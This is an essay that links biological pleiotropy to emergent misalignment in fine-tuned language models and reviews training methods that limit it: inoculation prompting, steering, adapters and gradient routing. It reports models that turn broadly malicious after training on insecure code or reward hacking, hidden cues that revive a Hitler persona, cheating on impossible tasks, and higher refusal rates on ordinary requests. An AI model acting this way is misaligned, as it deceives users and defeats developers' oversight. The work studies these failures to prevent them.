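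In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014) showed that these correlations can act as a memory. They simulated the evolution of a network of interactions that turns an embryo into an adult. The evolved networks could reproduce several adult forms that selection had favored in the past, even from a partial or corrupted embryo, and could also produce new combinations of features. Watson and colleagues explain this by an equivalence between natural selection on correlations and associative learning in neural networks, which strengthens the links between units that are active together.

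The simplest model of this kind gives each trait a value of +1 or −1. The link between traits *j* and *k* adds up their products over all the forms *p* that selection has favored:

$$B_{jk} = \sum_p s_j^{(p)} s_k^{(p)}$$

Suppose selection has favored two forms, (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, −1). The link between traits 1 and 2 and the link between traits 3 and 4 are each 1 + 1 = 2, while every link between the two pairs is 1 − 1 = 0. If an embryo starts with only trait 1 at +1 and trait 3 at −1, the links fill in the other two traits and give the second form. If it starts with only trait 1 at −1 and trait 3 at +1, the result is (−1, −1, +1, +1), which selection has never favored. The network can produce this new form because its links store which traits go together.

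Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, summarize the process as "correlation becomes causation". Two traits first vary together because the environment rewards the combination, and later because an internal link connects them. Watson and colleagues also distinguish learning that strengthens useful correlations from learning that merely strengthens frequent ones.

Pretraining may do something similar to a language model. It rewards the model for predicting text, so it should strengthen any association that helps prediction, including ones nobody would choose. If it links the habits of malicious characters in this way, fine-tuning the model on one habit might bring out the others. This is an inference from the comparison, but the Ducky experiment of Hahm and colleagues shows that such a link can form when documents give one character two unrelated habits.

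That experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining created the link between insecure code and malice. One could test the idea by pretraining small models on two collections of text in which two habits are equally common. The same characters would have both habits in the first collection, while each character would have at most one in the second. If the stored-association account is right, fine-tuning on one habit should bring out the other only in models pretrained on the first collection.

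Biological associations of this kind may last for millions of years. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes experiments in which researchers induced an extra-large "supersoldier" caste in several species of the ant genus *Pheidole*. It interprets the result as evidence that the ants had kept a developmental program unused for 45 to 60 million years. However, *Pheidole* colonies still produce ordinary soldiers, so much of the program may have stayed in use.

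### How organisms resolve existing conflicts

When one gene helps in some conditions and does harm in others, evolution can sometimes separate the effects. Zhang reviews several ways this happens.

The first is to limit when or where the gene is active. Deleting the yeast gene *PDR17* from a laboratory strain slows growth in one medium, called ETH, and improves it in another, called YPG. Wild strains from similar environments use the gene less in YPG than in ETH, as one would expect if evolution had eased this conflict. Qian and colleagues looked for such patterns in other yeast genes with conflicting effects and found signs of them in over 80% of the genes they tested. These signs do not show that the conflicts are fully resolved.

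A cell can also move a protein to where it does no harm. The yeast protein MIG1 can control other genes only when it is inside the nucleus. It is useful in a standard medium but harmful in one called OAK. In a strain adapted to conditions like OAK, the protein enters the nucleus in the standard medium and stays outside it in OAK.

Under both solutions, the gene could still do harm. If MIG1 entered the nucleus in OAK, it would presumably be harmful again. Similarly, the GPT-4.1 models that learned insecure code for a class seemed mostly well-behaved until the prompt contained the right cue.

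Gene duplication is a more thorough solution. Most mammals have one copy of *RNASE1*, whose enzyme breaks down two forms of RNA. Breaking down single-stranded RNA helps digest food, while breaking down double-stranded RNA probably helps defend against viruses. The gene was duplicated in an ancestor of the red-shanked douc, a leaf-eating monkey. One copy kept its activity against double-stranded RNA, and the other became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the monkey's acidic small intestine. The second copy's protein underwent nine changes, each of which reduced its activity against double-stranded RNA. With only one copy, selection would have blocked these changes, even though some of them were necessary for better digestion.

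Näsvall and colleagues evolved *Salmonella* bacteria carrying a gene with two weak activities. The gene could improve at both without being duplicated, but duplications occurred so often that specialized copies were the more likely outcome.

### Most knockout effects do not last

These solutions take time, so a new mutation should tend to have more side effects than one that selection has had time to act on. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) compared the effects of the same mutations in two strains of yeast whose genomes differ by about 0.5%. In the first strain, deleting one of 100 genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, changed the activity of a median of 37 genes. Only about 15% of these changes also occurred in the second strain. Among 184 traits of cell shape,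 the median share of changes that recurred was 29.8%.

The effects that recurred were more closely related to the deleted gene's normal function. About 10.8% of them involved genes that the transcription factor is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the effects that did not recur, which is no more than expected by chance. The exact share of recurring effects depends on the threshold for counting a change, because an effect just above the threshold in one strain and just below it in the other counts as different. At every threshold Liu and colleagues tried, the effects that did not recur were spread more widely.

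Liu and colleagues also compared natural genetic variants of different ages, using data from about 1,000 offspring of the two strains. Half of the 318 old variants affected the activity of only one gene, while 60.5% of the 385 new ones affected two or more. The difference is modest. Selection may reduce a variant's side effects over time, or it may eliminate variants that have many side effects, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. Transcription factors are also probably more pleiotropic than most genes.

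The comparison suggests checking which side effects of fine-tuning recur across closely related models and across datasets that teach the same lesson. But selection removes harmful side effects over generations, and nothing similar happens to a model unless its developers test for those effects and retrain it.

### The cost of complexity

If side effects are usually harmful, it may seem that each mutation should affect as few traits as possible. H. Allen Orr supported this view in 2000 with a calculation based on Fisher's space of traits, in which adaptation moves an organism toward an optimum. Suppose the optimum is at distance *z*, and a mutation moves the organism by a distance *r* in a random direction that involves *n* traits. The chance that it ends up closer to the optimum is approximately

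$$P = 1 - \Phi(x), \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mutation that moves the organism by a fifth of the distance to the optimum, the chance is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. Orr concluded that complex organisms adapt more slowly, a result that biologists call the cost of complexity.

He assumed that a mutation's total effect is the same size however many traits it affects. In the scaling formula $r = an^b$, this means that *b* is 0, whereas the estimates for yeast and *Arabidopsis* are both above 0.5. To see what this changes, we need the size of the benefit as well as its probability. A beneficial mutation also has to escape being lost by chance, and its probability of doing so is proportional to its advantage. Leaving out constants, the rate of adaptation is then

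$$U \propto n^{2b-1}\, M(x), \qquad M(x) = \int_x^\infty (y-x)^2\, \varphi(y)\, dy$$

where φ is the bell curve. *M* falls as *n* grows, because fewer mutations are beneficial. The factor $n^{2b-1}$ also falls if *b* is below 0.5, but rises if *b* is above it. The table shows the resulting rates, relative to mutations that affect one trait, when a mutation with one effect moves the organism by 4% of the distance to the optimum.

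| Traits affected | *b* = 0 (Orr) | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

With *b* at 0.7, adaptation is fastest when mutations affect an intermediate number of traits. Very high pleiotropy still slows adaptation, since a large step in a random direction nearly always reduces fitness. In *Arabidopsis*, Frachon and colleagues found the strongest signs of positive selection on variants with intermediate pleiotropy, as this calculation would predict. But the threshold for detecting effects may have inflated the estimates of *b*. Zhang also notes that the best level of pleiotropy depends on several parameters, so nobody knows whether real organisms are above or below that level.

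Developers may also want some behaviors to change together. Someone who trains a model to admit uncertainty about medicine would probably like it to do the same about law. A model whose behaviors were completely separate would have to be trained separately on every subject.

### Larger systems and broader lessons

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that organisms with more complex gene regulation should be better at finding such general solutions. He distinguishes recognizing the exact outline of a rattlesnake from recognizing snakes in general. His argument comes from machine learning, where a system's error on new cases rises as its number of adjustable parameters approaches the minimum needed to fit the training data exactly, then falls again in much larger systems. Researchers once expected that a system with too many parameters would memorize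 its training data and fail on new cases.

One explanation is that a large system can fit the same data in many ways, and more of its possible parameter settings produce simple, general solutions than idiosyncratic ones, so learning is more likely to find the general ones. Frank treats gene regulation as the parameters and past environments as the training data. He predicts that yeast generalize more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than yeast. He also expects older regulatory circuits to generalize better than recently evolved ones.

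The article presents no new data, and some of the theory it draws on concerns gradient-based learning, which natural selection only partly resembles. It also treats generalization as an advantage, whereas in emergent misalignment a model generalizes a lesson that its developers would prefer to keep narrow. Frank's argument fits Soligo and colleagues' comparison of narrow and general solutions fairly well, since the general solution was more stable and fitted the training data with a smaller change. If his argument also holds for fine-tuning, larger models may be as hard to change narrowly as small ones, or harder.

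Frank's prediction about older circuits is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that older variants affect fewer genes, because a circuit can work well in many environments while affecting only a few traits.

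## Training methods that limit spread

Evolution can separate a gene's effects by limiting where or when the gene acts, or by duplicating it. Developers can intervene more directly by changing the training text, altering a model's activations while it trains, or restricting which weights may change. With any of these methods, the model still has to learn the intended task. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a learning rate of zero would prevent emergent misalignment completely, but the model would also learn nothing.

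### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* first demonstrates this on two harmless habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. GPT-4.1 picked up both after fine-tuning on math answers written that way. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the finished model answered in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals and kept the Spanish. The Spanish instruction also weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a small Qwen model.

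The same method works on emergent misalignment. Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers on three datasets. These were the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is surprising that data as harmless as the third set cause misalignment, and even more so that an instruction about malice reduces it. In all three cases, the models kept the narrow behavior even without the instruction.

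The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training data less surprising. Suppose a model chooses between a good answer and a bad one, and gives the bad one the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where *u* is a score that depends on the weights. Training on the bad answer has the loss −ln *p*, so the pressure to raise the score is

$$-\frac{dL}{du} = 1 - p$$

If the original model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01, the pressure to change the weights is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the pressure falls to 0.1.

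If this explanation is right, the instruction's wording should matter, and it does. A placebo instruction that was similar to an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code failed to reduce misalignment. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that bring out the bad behavior more strongly before training also suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without fine-tuning a model for each one.

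The method has also worked at a much larger scale. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, according to Riché and colleagues. Riché and colleagues also warn that in reinforcement learning, an instruction to misbehave can lead the model to try more bad strategies. They add that the method does little when no prompt can bring out the behavior, for instance because the model refuses or doesn't yet have the ability.

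Inoculation can also suppress the narrow behavior. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise while training a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%. This may differ from the GPT-4.1 result because a request for insecure code makes the code less surprising, while a line about malice mainly makes the malice less surprising.

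### When the training context returns

Organisms also make a gene's activity depend on conditions. The bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of its lactose-digesting enzyme only when lactose is present. The switch responds to a sugar that the cell makes from lactose, but it also responds to IPTG, a synthetic compound of similar shape that the cell can't digest. Inoculated models seem to have a similar weakness, because prompts that only resemble the training instruction can bring the bad behavior back.

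One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* used 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After training on this data with no added instruction, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of them, the persona mostly or completely disappeared when the instruction was absent from the prompt. When it was present, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly 100% of answers, which is worse than without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the persona, though the rates varied greatly between training runs. When the researchers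 inoculated with a different instruction, only prompts worded very similarly to it triggered the persona.

Inoculated models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the prompt merely described the assistant as truth-seeking or honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not react this way.

Diluting bad data with good data has the same problem. In these experiments, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

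| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user who was bored on a road trip.

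Training on harmless chats after the insecure code seems to work much better than mixing the two. This may be because a mixture keeps rewarding insecure code in coding contexts, so the model can fit all the data by behaving badly only when it writes code. In sequential training, the second stage no longer rewards insecure code.

These tests mostly used answers written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. To approximate this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation instruction and then trained it on them. Given the exact training instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. In a related test, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help.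 Inoculation may therefore leave fewer triggers in production training than in these experiments, but it could still leave some.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing self-reports (examples of a model describing itself) into the unpopular-tastes data reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 more than inoculation did. Combining the two methods also reduced conditional misalignment. The comparison used only one dataset, and the largest amount of self-reports made the training set 50% bigger.

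Another option is to stop training early, without changing the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping there would have avoided 71% of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the models learned of the task. In the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues tracked, the coding skill was still improving well after misalignment appeared, so how well early stopping works evidently depends on the model. A checkpoint that shows no misalignment may also have a general tendency toward it that is still too weak for the standard questions to detect, as some of the models trained by Soligo and colleagues did.

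### Deleting or adding a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They look for directions in the activations that seem to represent the unwanted concept, then delete those directions throughout training, in both the forward and backward passes. The finished model runs without any deletion. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. The main drawback is that someone has to find and interpret the directions for each model. Nadaf adds that finding them requires a fine-tuned model that is already misaligned.

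Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that deletes only their persona direction. On insecure code, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control. Each condition had only one training run. The method kept most of the narrow skill, which Nadaf's deletion of the persona subspace did not, and the difference may come from the tasks. A model can write insecure code without playing a reckless character, whereas giving reckless advice is arguably part of that character.

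Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction instead of deleting it. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), researchers extract a persona vector by comparing evil answers with ordinary helpful ones, keeping a pair only if a judge scores the evil answer at least 50 for the trait and the helpful one below 50. They add this fixed vector to the activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

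A simple model shows why adding evil during training might reduce it later. Let *t* be the amount of a persona that best fits the training data. The steering supplies α of it and the weights learn the rest, *w*. Training stops changing the persona when

$$w + \alpha = t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = t - \alpha$$

After training, the developer removes the steering and only *w* remains. If *t* is 1 and the steering supplies 1, the weights learn none of the persona. If the developer instead steers away from the persona, with α = −1, the weights have to learn 2, twice as much as they would have learned without steering.

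This matches the backfire in Drake and Eberstadt's 7B model, which became more misaligned when they steered it away from its persona direction. This happened in all three of their training runs. In the first, misaligned answers rose roughly linearly, from 24% without steering to 37.8% at half strength and 51% at full strength. The formula predicts a linear rise in the persona, although the rate of misaligned answers need not rise in proportion to it.

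Penalties have also failed in ways that suggest the model compensated for them. Nadaf describes two published examples. One penalized a trait direction and failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. The other penalized features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned in the second pass through the data. A penalty discourages one way of fitting the training data, but training still pushes the model to find another.

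Anthropic's *Persona vectors* compares preventative steering to a vaccine. The researchers first tried steering against bad traits after training, which worked but made the model less intelligent. They report that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the original work did not evaluate this, although other kinds of steering are known to have unintended effects on safety.

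### A temporary adapter for the bad behavior

Riché and colleagues applied the same idea to weights. They first train a low-rank adapter on examples of only the unwanted behavior, from a different source than the task data. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task. With $B_uA_u$ for the first adapter and *BA* for the second, the model uses

$$W + B_uA_u + BA \ \text{ in training}, \qquad W + BA \ \text{ afterwards}$$

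Since the first adapter already supplies the bad behavior, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers call the first an inoculation adapter.

They compared the inoculation adapter with other methods in nine experiments, each using a dataset that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French, and wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, the inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength for each piece of text kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Concept ablation did worse overall, and a KL penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used did worst. This ranking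 is tentative because the uncertainty is large and the results differ a lot between experiments.

A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter trained on a different trait helped a little, but much less than one trained on the relevant trait.

The adapter also works when no prompt can make the original model show the unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on French text in a cipher it didn't know, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the original model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher.

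The simplest version of the adapter left no new triggers in the three experiments that tested for them with prompts that negated or resembled the inoculation instructions. An automated search for other triggers also found none. This makes sense because the context that explained the bad behavior during training was a set of weights, which users can't restore with a prompt.

### Confining what the model learns to chosen weights

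In gradient routing, developers decide in advance where a model may store what it learns from particular data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines the method as multiplying gradients by masks that depend on the training example, so a text about dangerous chemistry might update only one group of neurons.

A later version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides the weights into a part to keep and a part to remove, and prevents dangerous text from changing the part to keep. Restricting the updates isn't enough, because harmless text could still make the model depend on the removable part. The researchers therefore set that part to zero while training on harmless text, then set it to zero permanently at the end.

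A toy model shows how this works. Its output is *a* + *b*, where *a* is the weight to keep and *b* is the removable one. A harmless task needs an output of 1 and a dangerous task needs 3. Training on the harmless task uses only *a*, which becomes 1. Training on the dangerous task then changes only *b*, which becomes 2. Deleting *b* leaves an output of 1, which is right for the harmless task and wrong for the dangerous one. If training on the harmless task could have changed both weights, each might have become 0.5, and deleting *b* would have damaged performance on that task.

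*Gradient Routing* masks the gradients of activations, while *Beyond Data Filtering* masks the gradients of weights. Masking activation gradients changes the updates of many other weights and can still let dangerous text alter some weights it shouldn't.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks called experts. The goal is to move a model's existing hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove. Most shared weights stay frozen. Hazardous text updates only these removable experts and the router, while general text can't use the removable experts. The remaining experts then have to handle general tasks by themselves, and the hazardous knowledge they used to hold should fade.

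Routing training updates to a removable group of weights resembles gene duplication, but it would not by itself solve emergent misalignment. If all the insecure code updates one such group, removing it removes both the coding skill and the misalignment. Keeping it may preserve both, because weights anywhere in the model can activate persona directions that the rest of the model uses. Routing is better suited to removing knowledge completely than to separating two effects of the same examples.

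A training penalty, for example on connections between distant parts of the network, could encourage behaviors to separate without anyone deciding where each should go. In simulations by Clune and colleagues, such a penalty produced modules. It would probably have to apply from the start of pretraining, since fine-tuning begins with connections that already exist.

Penalizing only the size of the weight change is no substitute. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. As the penalty grew, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. Misaligned answers made up about 1% or less with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have prevented any.

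Nadaf restricted the direction of the weight change instead of its size. He calculated eight directions shared by the weight changes that training had produced in three published misaligned models, then fine-tuned a model while blocking changes along them. The log-probability margin he used to measure misalignment fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when he blocked eight random directions. The share of written answers that were misaligned fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%.

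The restriction had a much larger side effect on how well the model could play a capable but bad character when asked, which Nadaf also measured. This score fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under the random restriction. A developer might accept this drop in a medical assistant, but a novelist who wants help writing a villain would notice it. The drop also suggests that the shared weight directions support playing bad characters in general, whether or not the model is asked to.

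### Why edits after training failed

It would be more convenient to fine-tune normally and cut the misalignment out afterwards. Nadaf tried three such edits, and none of them worked.

For one edit, he tried to remove the model's standing tendency to be bad while keeping its ability to portray a bad author when asked. The removal reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency. This was his least sensitive test, so he could have missed a modest separation between the two.

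In another attempt, he subtracted the persona directions from the weight changes of the three published models. These directions made up only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting them did not reduce broad misalignment. Where the subtraction had a measurable effect, it weakened the narrow behavior more than the broad misalignment.

Nadaf's most informative edit removed the persona directions from the weights that write to the model's activations. He then added the directions back to the activations at increasing strengths to see how much it took to make the model misaligned. If the edit had removed the underlying structure, the model should have needed a higher strength than before. Instead, it became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited model, 0.15, and its misalignment then rose somewhat more steeply. When he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about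 97% of what he found lay in the space spanned by the directions he had removed.

All three edits use the same simple method to translate directions in the activations into directions in the weights. Nadaf found that the translated directions overlap no more than expected by chance with the weight changes that matter. The changes made by fine-tuning are about a hundred times more concentrated in the eight shared directions. He restricted those directions during training but did not try removing them afterwards. His results show only that edits using this translation fail in one model.

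A drop in misaligned answers can mean that a behavior was removed or only suppressed, so Nadaf suggests that anyone who claims to have removed it should measure how strong a push brings it back. This test is stricter than asking the standard questions again. It should also apply to methods used during training, most of which researchers have evaluated only by the finished models' answers.

### When spread is useful

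Riché and colleagues object to testing methods only on whether they keep a narrow behavior narrow. Such a test favors any method that blocks generalization, but developers often want a good habit to spread. In their own comparison, which also required the wanted trait to generalize, the KL penalty came last, although it had confined bad medical advice very well in experiments by Soligo and colleagues.

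*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good behavior can spread as bad behavior does. The team described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations about them in 12 fields. In one, an engineer with 50 minutes before a VIP visit wants to change the software on a fleet of warehouse robots to brighten their lights. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

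The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three others. It also matched or exceeded the other model on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

Because the training data covered 12 fields, some of this improvement may come from direct practice instead of spread. The team therefore trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of these gains were significant, as was one decline. The biggest reported gain was on impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.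 On questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, the score rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

The most important control used the same conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved seven. The choice of what to reward therefore mattered more than the topics or the new data. Similarly, in the educational control for insecure code, similar material had a very different effect when the training presented it as educational.

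The drawback was a more cautious model, which refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions that both models answered. The gains were smaller, averaging 3.6 points, on tests built from real user traffic, which are probably a better guide to what users would notice.

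In genetic terms, this would be a favorable correlated response, since selecting for good conduct in health improved conduct elsewhere. But across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 on average, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. These figures compare finished models, which also differ in size and training, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when training changes a single model. Still, the weak correlations make it unlikely that all good behavior depends on one general tendency.

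Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the beneficially trained model on bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Both learned the narrow lesson, but it spread much less in the first:

| Test | Change without reinforcement learning | Change after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Misalignment questions | −0.36 | −0.08 |
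| General alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

This is close to what the methods for limiting spread try to achieve, but it doesn't change the harmful training. One possible reason is that the earlier training tied good conduct so firmly to the model's usual character that training on bad medical advice could no longer change the whole character. If so, the earlier training changed many behaviors together in a good direction but made them harder to change together in a bad one, and a single table of correlations could not describe both effects.

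The comparison has a serious gap, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The other model had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Fine-tuning the standard model from the earlier comparisons on the same bad advice would help settle this. The team also warns that training that makes a good character harder to change could do the same for a bad one.
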